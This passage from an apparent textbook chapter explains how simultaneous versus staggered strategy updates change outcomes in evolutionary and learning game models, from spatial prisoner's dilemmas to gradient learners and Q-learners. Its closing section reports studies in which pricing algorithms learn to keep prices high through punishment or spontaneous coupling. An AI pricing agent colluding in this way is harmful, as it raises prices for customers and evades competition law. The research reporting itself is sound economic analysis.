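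The agents would also need to plan for each other's replies and to deal with the same few partners instead of an anonymous crowd. An agent that only picks the best response to the current draft doesn't plan for replies. A Q-learner that values future payoffs might learn to allow for its rival's next reply, which matters for algorithms that take turns setting prices. For a pair of negotiating agents, a forecaster could check the log for how often both revised before either saw the other's change. If that happens in a large share of revisions, the deadline theorems are a poor basis for a forecast.

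## Cooperation on networks, and how simulations mislead

In the prisoner's dilemma, imitators who meet at random end up defecting. Cooperation can survive if players meet and copy only their neighbors, because cooperators then form clusters and mostly play each other. Much of the evidence for this comes from computer simulations, and a dispute in the early 1990s showed that some of it depends on the order in which the program updates the players.

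### The dispute over Nowak and May's grid

In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, Nowak and May (1992) put cooperators and defectors on a square grid, where each player played its eight nearest neighbors and itself. Against a cooperator, a cooperator got 1 and a defector got $b$, with $b$ between 1 and 2. All other payoffs were 0. Then all players copied the highest scorer in their neighborhood at the same moment. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, in patterns that kept changing. In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) describes a version without self-play in which, for some values of $b$, the share of cooperators stays near 30 percent from most starting points.

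Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran the model on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the center. Under simultaneous revision they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. They then made the time steps so short that at most one player revised in each, while keeping the average rate of revision per player the same. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. The same happened from any starting point with at least one defector.

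To see why the schedule matters, suppose $b = 1.9$ and a straight edge separates a large block of cooperators from a large block of defectors. A defector on the edge has three cooperating neighbors and scores 5.7. A cooperator on the edge has five and also plays itself, so it scores 6. Every defector on the edge will therefore copy the cooperators when it revises. If they all revise together, the whole row switches and the edge moves one row into the defectors' block, still straight.

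If players revise one at a time, the first defector to switch gives the defector on either side of it a fourth cooperator to exploit. Those two now score 7.6, while the best cooperator they can see scores 7, so they keep defecting and the cooperators' advance stalls. The player that switched also sees their 7.6 and will go back to defecting if it revises next.

Defectors can still advance at corners under both schedules, because a defector at the corner of a defecting block has five cooperating neighbors and scores 9.5, more than the 9 that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators gets. Cooperators make up for these losses along straight edges only if the defectors there switch together. This balance requires $5b > 9$ and $3b < 6$, so $b$ must lie between 1.8 and 2.

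Huberman and Glance objected that most societies have no clock making everybody act at once. But they also tried one-at-a-time updates with delayed scores, so that players copied whoever had been doing best some time earlier. Longer delays produced more cooperation in the long run, so their all-defector result depends on players having up-to-date information as well as on the update schedule.

In a 1994 reply, recounted in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009), Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May found that cooperation also survives one-at-a-time revision for some values of $b$, and that the two schedules lead to different outcomes for $b$ between 1.8 and 2. They also argued that simultaneous revision suits the many species in which a phase of interaction comes before a phase of reproduction. Nowak later gave an example without self-play at $b = 1.59$, just below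 the range of 1.6 to 1.67 where the two schedules lead to different outcomes in that version of the game. In his example, a block of nine cooperators spreads through a population of defectors even though only one player revises at a time.

Huberman and Glance showed that cooperators and defectors coexist in the sensitive range only if players revise their strategies simultaneously. However, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) report in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that Huberman and Glance tested only one value of $b$. The reply to Huberman and Glance showed that clusters can protect cooperators even when players don't all revise at the same time.

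Saif and Gade measured how much simultaneity the coexistence needs. They set $b = 1.83$ and had each player revise independently with the same probability $p$. Cooperators survived only if $p$ was above about 0.9, so everyone ended up defecting if about one player in ten sat out each update. The long-run share of cooperators jumped at the threshold instead of rising gradually. Just below it, cooperators and defectors coexisted for a very long time before cooperation collapsed, so a short run would have missed the collapse.

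### Snowdrift games

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Both get 1 if they share the work and 0 if neither shovels. If only one shovels, that driver gets $1-r$ and the other gets $1+r$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. Each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, so a population of imitators who meet at random ends up with a share $1-r$ of cooperators, the players who shovel. Putting the players on a grid can raise or lower this share.

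Hauert's simulation site, EvoLudo, compares simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision on a grid for two kinds of strategy. If each player either always cooperates or always defects, the grid reduces cooperation under both schedules, relative to a population that meets at random. If players instead cooperate with a probability that can evolve, the grid's effect depends on the schedule. With simultaneous revision, the average probability of cooperating was about 10 percent, at payoffs that support 30 percent under random meeting. With one-at-a-time revision, it ended above the random-meeting level. The two comparisons also use different imitation rules, so mixed strategies may not be the only reason the grid increased cooperation under one-at-a-time revision.

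In *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games*, Hauert (2002) studied a much wider range of games on 51 by 51 grids, with three imitation rules and populations that started with 20 or 80 percent cooperators. The update schedule made surprisingly little difference. Adding randomness to the imitation rule changed the outcome much more.

Roca and colleagues objected that these runs were too short. Hauert let each population settle for 24 generations and averaged over the next 24, but Roca and colleagues estimated that imitation rules with a random element need more than ten times as long. Yet they reached the same conclusion about timing in their own longer simulations. In their 2009 review, they call an effect of synchronicity "the exception rather than the rule". That is reassuring about games in general, but a forecaster who studies one game still has to find out whether it is an exception.

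### Hubs that revise rarely

On a grid, everyone has the same number of neighbors. Many real networks are closer to scale-free, with a few highly connected hubs and many members with few links. On such networks, the outcome can depend on who revises most often, even if no two players ever revise at the same time.

In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) gave each player $i$ a Poisson clock with its own rate $\lambda_i$. When the clock rings, the player copies one of its neighbors, chosen with probability proportional to $1 + \delta f$, where $f$ is that neighbor's payoff and $\delta$ is the strength of selection. A player's payoff is $b$ times the share of its neighbors who cooperate, minus a cost $c$ if the player cooperates.

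Each run starts with one cooperator in a random position among $N-1$ defectors and ends when everyone has the same strategy. If payoffs had no effect, the cooperator would take over with probability $1/N$. Meng and colleagues call cooperation favored if the probability is higher than $1/N$, and look for the ratio $b/c$ at which cooperation becomes favored.

If everyone revises at the same rate and has a similar number of neighbors, the threshold is about the average number of neighbors, $\langle k \rangle$. In simulations with equal rates, about 100 players and an average of six neighbors each, scale-free networks had the highest threshold and the lattice had the lowest. When each player's update rate was $1/k_i$, where $k_i$ is its number of neighbors, the order reversed, and the threshold for scale-free networks was below six. Rates proportional to $k_i$ made scale-free networks even worse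 for cooperation than equal rates did.

When a player revises, its cooperating and defecting neighbors compete to be its model. A cooperator pays $c$, but tends to have more cooperating neighbors than a defector does. If it has $Q$ more on average, they are worth $bQ/\langle k \rangle$ to it, so it has the higher payoff when

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{\langle k \rangle}{Q}.$$

When all nodes update at the same rate, $Q$ is 1 and the usual threshold applies. Hubs that update slowly raise $Q$ above 1 and hubs that update quickly lower it, because a hub needs time to spread its strategy to its neighbors.

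Meng and colleagues illustrate this with a double star: two linked hubs, each with its own set of leaves. A leaf's only neighbor is its hub, so it copies the hub whenever it revises. For cooperation to take over, it usually has to reach one hub, spread to that hub's leaves, pass to the other hub and spread to the remaining leaves. A hub that has just become a cooperator still has mostly defecting leaves, and it will probably copy one of them if it revises too soon. If the hub rarely revises, it keeps cooperating while its leaves switch to cooperation.

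The exact threshold comes from tracing strategies backward, from each player to the neighbor it copied. These trails move over the network like random walks, and a trail that has reached player $i$ moves on at rate $\lambda_i$. Pick a player with probability proportional to its number of neighbors, take $n$ random steps from it, and let $T_n$ be the expected time until the trails from the two ends meet. The threshold is then

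$$C^* = \frac{T_2}{T_3 - T_1}.$$

For a double star with 49 leaves on each hub, or 100 players in all, the equations of Meng and colleagues give these values at $\delta = 0.01$:

| Hub's update rate | Leaves that copy the hub before it next revises | Threshold for $b/c$ | Chance that one cooperator takes over if $b = 2c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 of a leaf's | 98% | 1.06 | 1.009% |
| Same as a leaf's | 50% | 2.54 | 0.995% |
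| 50 times a leaf's | 2% | 27.5 | 0.76% |

The thresholds differ widely, but the chances in the last column are all close to the 1 percent that a cooperator would have if payoffs had no effect. They are so close because selection is weak at $\delta = 0.01$, so payoffs barely affect whom a player copies. Meng and colleagues needed ten million runs per setting to measure such small differences. They chose weak selection because under strong selection a lone cooperator dies out before it can spread. Their result therefore shows which networks and update rates help cooperation, but a ratio above the threshold doesn't mean a population will probably end up cooperating.

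The advantage of slow hubs also depends on players copying neighbors with high payoffs. Meng and colleagues discuss an experiment in which hubs did not increase cooperation among people playing a prisoner's dilemma on networks. The players responded to how much their neighbors cooperated, which made the network irrelevant. The experiment didn't vary how often people revised their strategies, so it didn't test how update rates affect human players.

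For engineers who can set the update rates of autonomous systems, Meng and colleagues offer an algorithm, OptUpRat, that searches for the rates with the lowest threshold:

1. Start with equal rates.
2. Solve a system of linear equations for the expected meeting times of the trails, and compute the threshold.
3. Work out how the threshold would respond to a small change in each player's rate.
4. Adjust all the rates in the direction that lowers the threshold, and repeat until they stop changing.

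The algorithm generally slowed the hubs and sped up players with few neighbors. Even on a lattice the best rates were unequal, although the threshold fell much less than on a scale-free network. Solving the equations becomes impractical for large networks, since the computing time grows with the sixth power of the number of players. The computing time for a faster approximation grows with the third power, and its thresholds matched simulations on contact networks from an office building and a high school. Where even the approximation is too slow, it helps to have the player with more neighbors in each linked pair revise less often.

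### Checking a simulation

A forecaster who relies on a simulation can test whether its outcome comes from the update schedule. The first thing to vary is the share of players who revise together. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) describes a simple way to do this, in which $n$ randomly chosen players out of $N$ revise at each step, with $n$ anywhere from 1 to $N$. Several values are necessary, including some close to $N$, because a comparison of the two extremes wouldn't show that Saif and Gade's cooperators needed 90 percent of players to revise together. (A later section covers a similar experiment with pricing algorithms.)

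The schedules should also give each player the same number of revisions. On a 99 by 99 grid, a hundred simultaneous updates give every player a hundred revisions, while a hundred single updates reach only about one player in a hundred. Roca and colleagues rescale time to correct for this, as Huberman and Glance did with their short steps. The number of games between revisions should stay fixed too, because changing it can by itself change which equilibrium the population reaches. If the level of cooperation seems to have settled, it's worth running the simulation ten times as long, especially near a value of $p$ or $b$ at which the outcome changes.

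When players revise simultaneously, they move together, and each responds to scores that the others' moves are about to make outdated. Having players revise one at a time using delayed scores separates these two effects. If cooperation comes back, as it did for Huberman and Glance, outdated information is enough to sustain it, and a real population without a common clock might cooperate for that reason.

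Ties can matter when every payoff is a multiple of a few numbers. In a version of Nowak and May's game without self-play, Roca and colleagues found a jump in cooperation at $b = 1.4$ that was absent at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbors scores the same as a cooperator with seven, so the outcome can depend on how the program breaks ties. Changing the tie rule or shifting the payoffs slightly will show whether it does.

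The replacement rule needs to be tested separately from the schedule, because anyone who changes both together can't tell which of them changed the outcome. *Nonequivalence of updating rules in evolutionary games under high mutation rates* (Kaiping, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) compared two rules that both replace one individual at a time. In one, individuals with high payoffs reproduce more, and in the other they survive longer. In a public goods game with punishment, this change alone turned a population of mostly defectors into one with a cooperative majority.

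Starting points should include different shares of cooperators as well as random and symmetrical arrangements. Saif and Gade got the same final state with anywhere from 10 to 50 percent defectors at the start, which makes their threshold more credible. The kaleidoscope patterns that grow from a single defector, by contrast, need a symmetrical start and simultaneous revision. The starting point can even reverse a comparison between networks. Meng and colleagues note that studies which start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors have found scale-free networks better for cooperation than regular ones, while studies that start with one cooperator and use equal update rates have found them worse. (Those studies also differ in their update rules, which Meng and colleagues consider the underlying reason.)

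An outcome is probably an artifact of the schedule if it disappears as soon as a few players sit out each update and if it relies on a change that several players have to make at once. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010), players can treat each opponent differently, and cooperation takes over only under simultaneous revision. Two players who defect against each other can then both switch to cooperation at once, which can't happen if they revise one at a time. In *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma* (2014), each player aspires to a certain payoff. Moderate aspirations increase cooperation under simultaneous revision, because whole clusters of dissatisfied defectors can switch together, but reduce it when players revise one at a time.

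Such an outcome can still be a good forecast for a population whose members revise together, like a species with one breeding season a year. A modeler who defends simultaneous revision on these grounds should measure what share of members take part in each revision. On Saif and Gade's grid, cooperation would not persist even if 85 percent took part.

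## Cooperation among agents that learn to reciprocate

On a network, cooperators do well because they mostly meet each other. Repeated meetings can protect cooperation even when everyone meets everyone, because players can respond to what their partners just did. Whether a population learns to reciprocate can depend on how much each agent changes its strategy at each update, even if all agents update at the same times.

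### Reactive strategies

In the version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma used here, a player who cooperates in a round incurs a cost $c$ and gives its partner a larger benefit $b$. A player who defects does neither.

A reactive strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, $p$, is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness, $q$, is the chance of cooperating after the partner defected.

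| Strategy | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | between 0 and 1 |

The difference $r = p - q$ is the player's degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both unconditional strategies.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Player 2 cooperates with probability $q_2$ after a defection and $q_2 + r_2$ after a cooperation, so

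$$x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1.$$

Player 1's average payoff is therefore

$$b x_2 - c x_1 = b q_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

Player 1 raises its payoff by cooperating more if $r_2 > c/b$ and by cooperating less if $r_2 < c/b$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 1/2$, a partner who plays tit-for-tat makes cooperation worthwhile. A partner with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ doesn't, because it cooperates with defectors too often. If $r_2 = c/b$, player 1 gets the same payoff whatever it does. For a partner with $p = 1$, this happens when its forgiveness is $1 - c/b$.

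### Equal and unequal learning rates

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 gradient learners with $b = 1$ and $c = 1/2$. Each learner started with a random $p$ and $q$. At every step, all agents played each other and then simultaneously adjusted $p$ and $q$ to raise their own average payoff. Both probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999.

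When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting, with a payoff of about 0.0005 per round. When each agent had its own fixed rate, drawn from the range 0.01 to 0.39, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which has a payoff of about 0.499, compared with 0.4995 if everyone cooperated unconditionally. The average learning rate and the revision schedule were the same in both cases.

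At first, forgiveness collapses in both populations. Only about one agent in eight starts with a degree of reciprocity above 1/2, so every agent gains by lowering both $p$ and $q$. The fastest learners soon defect almost all the time, while the slowest have barely changed. From then on, a slow learner mostly meets defectors, so it uses its forgiveness in nearly every round and gains by lowering it. Its reciprocity hardly affects its payoff because its partners rarely cooperate. Against a population that always defects, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Slow learners that started with a high $p$ can therefore lose their forgiveness and keep their reciprocity.

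Eventually every agent has the lowest possible forgiveness. At this point the population with unequal rates has a lower average reciprocity than the other one, but its most reciprocal agents are more reciprocal. These agents have a large influence on each other. When forgiveness is at its minimum, a partner with degree of reciprocity $r_2$ pushes the $p$ of an agent with degree $r_1$ up or down in proportion to

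$$\frac{(b r_2 - c)(1 + r_2)}{(1 - r_1 r_2)^2}.$$

If both players have a degree of 0.9, the push is about 21. A partner who always defects contributes −0.5, so one partner with a degree of 0.9 outweighs 42 defectors. If both have a degree of 0.6, the push is only 0.39, too little to offset a single defector. The difference comes from the denominator, which reflects that two highly reciprocal players who happen to cooperate once will keep cooperating for many rounds.

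Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates at this stage to test whether the outcome was already settled. The population that had reached this stage with unequal rates still went on to cooperate when the researchers gave everyone the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had reached it with equal rates still went on to defect when they made the rates unequal.

Cooperation recovers first among the most reciprocal agents, then spreads to the rest. Agents already playing tit-for-tat begin to forgive before any agent has stopped defecting unconditionally. As they cooperate more, the others also gain from reciprocating. By step 5,800 every agent had the maximum $p$, and average forgiveness was 0.41. Forgiveness then rose towards 0.5, the level at which the partners' degree of reciprocity falls to $c/b$ and agents no longer gain by cooperating more.

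A few agents lowered their reciprocity to exploit the others' forgiveness, and the rest responded by forgiving less. One agent was still exploiting the others when the run ended at step 25,000. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the run with a weighted sample of 125 agents and learning rates 100 times as large. After ten billion more updates, the exploiting agent had also come close to generous tit-for-tat.

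### Which parts of this result are proved

Wolfe and Plotkin prove two conditions for a population whose forgiveness is at its minimum. Let $s$ be an agent's degree of reciprocity.

- If the population average of $(bs-c)(1+s)$ is positive, every agent reaches tit-for-tat in finitely many steps, provided that forgiveness stays fixed at its minimum.
- Multiply each positive term in that average by $1/(1-0.998s)^2$, the largest value its denominator can give it. If the average is still negative, every agent ends up always defecting. This holds even if forgiveness is free to change.

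Both conditions apply for any positive learning rates. If the population contains only tit-for-tat players and defectors, the first requires slightly more than a third to play tit-for-tat. The second is so strict that a single tit-for-tat player among 2,500 agents violates it. Neither simulated population met either condition when its forgiveness first reached the minimum. The population with equal learning rates met the second condition by step 1,900, so its collapse into defection was certain from then on. The other began to forgive before it met the first condition, so the evidence that it recovers comes from simulation.

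By a further theorem, if all agents have the maximum reciprocity, generous tit-for-tat is the only resting point for their forgiveness. But if every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, even by one part in a million, every partner's degree of reciprocity falls below $c/b$, so everyone gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that the agents then never return to generous tit-for-tat if they all share a learning rate $\eta$ with $\eta b \le (1-c/b)^2$. Wolfe and Plotkin's rate of 0.2 is below the limit of 0.25.

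When agents learn at different rates, the slow learners keep enough reciprocity for the population to recover from small shocks. In 500 simulations of random small shocks to part or all of a population of 250, full reciprocity always returned when the rates were unequal and never did when they were equal.

### How far the result extends

Wolfe and Plotkin varied the benefit-to-cost ratio $b/c$, the spread of the learning rates and the population size. Cooperation became more common as $b/c$ rose. A wider spread of rates allowed cooperation at lower values of $b/c$, although at some values no spread was enough. Identical settings could lead to either outcome with 10 agents, but the settings almost completely determined the outcome with 1,000.

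Reciprocity can also be preserved without unequal rates. Learners with equal rates approached generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to every update. Noise didn't keep isolated pairs cooperating, however, and 98.9 percent of them were cooperating less than 5 percent of the time by step 1,240.

The model makes several assumptions that could change the outcome. Agents calculate their exact gradient against the whole population, whereas real learners would have to estimate it from a sample. They use only reactive strategies, and their learning rates never change. The starting population also contains every combination of $p$ and $q$, which matters because slow learners can preserve existing reciprocity but can't create it.

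The last point matters for AI agents because copies of one model may all start with nearly the same strategy, in which case a spread of learning rates has little diversity to preserve. A forecaster would want to know how reciprocal the most reciprocal agents are at release, as well as how fast each agent learns.

The final state also depends on the learning rule. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents learn how often to use each of many reactive strategies instead of adjusting a single one. Their population also passed through defection and tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, but then cycled between that strategy, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100 percent during these cycles.

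### Reciprocity when agents revise one at a time

Wolfe and Plotkin contrast their model with the one in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2022), where interactions and updates happen one at a time between randomly chosen agents. In that model too, two gradient learners who only face each other typically fail to reach full cooperation. A large population can reach it because each agent rarely meets the same partner again.

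The two models therefore reach cooperation under different schedules and for different reasons. Comparing them doesn't show the effect of the schedule itself, since Wolfe and Plotkin didn't test their learners updating one at a time.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* compares simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision among players who copy others who earn more and sometimes adopt a random new strategy. Their strategies can depend on the last two rounds. Under simultaneous revision, populations of 1,000 reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games tested, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. Under one-at-a-time revision, populations of 1,000 reached it in almost all games, while populations of 100 failed to reach it in some. Small populations also failed in many games under simultaneous revision, so population size mattered more than the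 schedule.

Random new strategies probably help explain why the schedule mattered so little. In the main simulations, one update in a hundred introduced a strategy from anywhere in the strategy space, so reciprocity could return after it had disappeared. Gradient learners without noise do not get random new strategies in this way.

### Small steps between two equilibria

Learning rates can also decide the outcome between just two agents. Martucci and colleagues study Q-learners who remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round. Each has four possible policies. Two of them form equilibria when both players use them:

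- All-Defect always defects.
- Grim Trigger cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise.

All agents also act at random with a small fixed probability, so two Grim Trigger players can return to cooperation by chance. (Grim Trigger resembles the reward-and-punishment strategies of some pricing algorithms.)

Like the Q-learners described earlier, the agents learn in phases (here, equal-length batches of rounds) and revise with inertia. When an agent revises, it moves the values that guide its actions a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newly learned values. If $\alpha = 1$, it switches to its best response at once.

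Changing $\alpha$ does not affect which policy is the best response to which, so the equilibria stay the same, but their basins change. At $\alpha = 1$, a random start leads to Grim Trigger with probability 1/4. For smaller $\alpha$, Martucci and colleagues prove only that this probability lies between 1/16 and 3/4.

Suppose player 1 starts with All-Defect and player 2 with Grim Trigger. Each player's best response is to adopt the other's policy, so at $\alpha = 1$ they behave like the mismatched hunters under independent revision and are equally likely to end at either equilibrium.

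With very small steps, both can update every time and still change policy at different moments. What matters is the difference in value between defecting and cooperating after mutual cooperation. Player 1 starts with defection ahead by $d_1$, but the newly learned values put cooperation ahead by $g$. Player 2 starts with cooperation ahead by $d_2$, but its newly learned values put defection ahead by $h$. If $\tau$ is the number of updates multiplied by $\alpha$, player 1's difference is

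$$(d_1 + g)\,e^{-\tau} - g,$$

which reaches zero at $\tau = \ln(1 + d_1/g)$. Player 2's reaches zero at $\tau = \ln(1 + d_2/h)$. The pair ends at Grim Trigger if player 1 gets there first, which happens when $d_1/g < d_2/h$. A large $g$ therefore favors cooperation, and a large $h$ favors defection.

If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equally likely to take any value up to the same maximum, the probability of ending at Grim Trigger is $1 - h/(2g)$ when $g$ is larger than $h$ and $g/(2h)$ when $g$ is smaller. In two example prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agents act at random 10 percent of the time and value a payoff one round later at 75 percent of the same payoff now.

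| Payoff if both cooperate | Payoff if both defect | $g$ | $h$ | Grim Trigger, $\alpha = 1$ | Grim Trigger, very small $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.692 | 0.205 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.485 | 50% | 39% |

Smaller steps favor cooperation in the first game and defection in the second. Mutual defection has a relatively high payoff in the second game, so player 2 has more to gain by giving up Grim Trigger and player 1 has less to gain by adopting it.

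In simulations, these formulas predicted outcomes well for $\alpha$ below about one half. In one setting, reducing $\alpha$ raised the share of runs that reached Grim Trigger by close to 150 percent over all random starts. Engineers usually choose small steps for stability, and here the step size also affects whether the agents cooperate. But the simulations used exact values for each action, while real agents have to estimate them from a limited number of rounds.

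### Noise from small batches

When agents learn from a limited batch of interactions, their estimates fluctuate, and those fluctuations can help cooperation. Martucci and colleagues cite *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), which studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma between agents that remember one round. Finite batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with learning without sampling noise.

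Geng and colleagues show that the size of the fluctuations is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of samples in a batch, so a batch one quarter as large doubles them. In their simulations of a Q-learner playing a stag hunt against itself, the learner escaped mutual defection faster with smaller batches. Moves between the equilibria become exponentially rarer as batches grow, much as rare errors make such moves exponentially slow in large populations.

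But noise moves learners in both directions. Geng and colleagues find that agents that rarely explore move from defection to cooperation more often than back if cooperation is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, hare is risk-dominant, so by the same argument the learner would spend more of its time on hare. Small batches would move it away from hare sooner, but hare would still be the long-run forecast.

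### When moves are staggered

In the models so far, both players act at the same time within a round. Players can also take turns, as when two agents alternate in helping each other. The timing of moves can vary independently of the timing of strategy revisions. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, players take turns within each round, and the members of the population also revise their strategies one at a time.

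Whether players move simultaneously or in turn affects how they recover from a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. If they move simultaneously, each player then defects every other round, so half of their moves are still cooperative. If they move in turn, each copies the other's defection, and both keep defecting until another mistake.

The effect is worse for win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. When players move simultaneously, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which they cooperate again. When they alternate, it starts a repeating sequence of two defections and one cooperation that only another mistake can end.

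Reactive strategies have the same long-run averages whether players move simultaneously or take turns. The equation $x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1$ holds whether player 2 responds to a move from the previous round or to one made a moment ago. Tit-for-tat players who occasionally err cooperate half the time in both cases, and taking turns only makes the stretches of cooperation and defection longer. Having the agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's model take turns would therefore not change the payoffs, the gradients or the threshold of $c/b$.

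In a fixed environment with alternating moves and no errors, a strategy with $p = 1$ sustains cooperation as an equilibrium if its forgiveness is at most $1 - c/b$. This maximum is exactly the level that Wolfe and Plotkin's learners approach. Earlier studies of fixed environments found similar patterns of cooperation under simultaneous and alternating moves.

Taking turns and moving simultaneously lead to more different results when the players' actions change their environment. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, cooperating always takes 1 from a player's payoff, but the benefit it provides is 2 in a good environment and 1.5 in a degraded one. Mutual cooperation keeps the environment good, and mutual defection degrades it. Populations of 50 imitators generally cooperated less when players took turns than when they moved simultaneously. One explanation is that the environment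 can change between the two moves of a round, so a defector may leave its partner with more of the damage.

Cooperation was higher with alternating moves in only one region of the settings tested. There, a defection on the latest move always degraded the environment, and cooperating right after a partner's defection restored it with low or moderate probability. When that probability was 50 percent, alternating players cooperated 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in an environment that was always good and 13 percent in one that was always degraded.

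## Collusion among pricing algorithms

Two firms that sell similar products face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each gains by undercutting the other. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements to keep prices high, so it might not cover algorithms that learn to keep them high without communicating. Researchers have tested whether algorithms learn to do this, and the answer depends partly on when the algorithms change their prices.

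Several of these studies use the same model market. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and customers buy from one of two firms or from neither. If each firm charges its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. With only these two prices available, the profits per potential customer are:

| Your price | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
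|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The collusion index places the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

The index is 0 if both firms charge the competitive price and 1 if both charge the monopoly price. It measures only profits, whereas many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts.

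### Simultaneous and alternating prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two Q-learners setting prices simultaneously in this market. Each chose among 15 prices and could respond to both firms' prices from the previous period. In 1,000 runs with one typical setting, the index averaged 0.85, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

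To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded with a cut of its own, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish, earned little more than the competitive profit.

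In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), two Q-learners took turns setting prices, and each responded only to its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, including 241 at the monopoly price. When one firm was forced to cut its price from the monopoly level, a short price war followed, and that firm lost more than it gained from the cut. With 25 possible prices, the algorithms almost never reached an equilibrium. They usually undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. This cycle still kept average profits above the competitive level.

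Klein considers it very unlikely that competing algorithms would update at exactly the same time, as Calvano and colleagues assume. Calvano and colleagues object that the alternating moves in Klein's model commit a firm to its price for two periods, which may itself make coordination easier, and that real software can change a price very quickly.

### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, call an algorithm's learning "asynchronous" if it updates its estimate only for the price it charged, and "synchronous" if it also works out what every other price would have earned and updates all its estimates. In both cases, the two firms set their prices at the same time.

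Asker and colleagues simulated two firms selling identical products, with a unit cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. In the competitive equilibria, prices are just above cost. They ran each version 100 times:

| What the algorithm learns from | Final price, only current profit counts | Median final price, future profit also counts |
|---|---|---|
| The price it charged | median 8.34 | 10.00 |
| The same, plus the fact that demand falls as price rises | between 2.03 and 3.84 | 7.50 |
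| Every possible price | median 2.13 | 6.25 |

(In the last column, the algorithms could also respond to the previous period's prices and chose from a coarser set.)

In the first version, each algorithm starts by overestimating the profit from every price and lowers its estimates as it tries prices out. Eventually both happen to charge the same high price, and its profit exceeds their current estimates for all the others. They then keep charging it, so neither learns that undercutting would earn more. Experimenting with random prices only partly corrected this. Even at the highest rate tested, with experiments over the first 10,000 rounds, the median final price was 4.15, about twice the competitive level. Adding competitors lowered prices more. When the algorithms counted only current profit, prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two firms, in 72 percent of runs with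 three and in 12 percent with five.

These results are about how an algorithm learns from the prices it has charged. In the rest of this section, "asynchronous" refers only to when firms change their prices.

### Spontaneous coupling

Algorithms without memory can reach high prices by a second route, which does depend on timing. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call it spontaneous coupling. It works as follows in the two-price market, if only current profit counts:

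1. Both algorithms charge the high price, and their estimates for it approach 0.337.
2. One of them tries the low price, earns 0.368 and starts to prefer it. The other now earns only 0.118 from the high price, so it soon switches too.
3. Both charge the low price, and their estimates for it fall towards 0.223. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it stay close to where they were.
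4. When the estimate for the low price falls below the one for the high price, each algorithm switches back. If they switch together, both earn 0.337 again, and the cycle restarts.

The two algorithms move together because each one's profit depends on what both do. Neither punishes the other or even keeps track of whether it has a rival.

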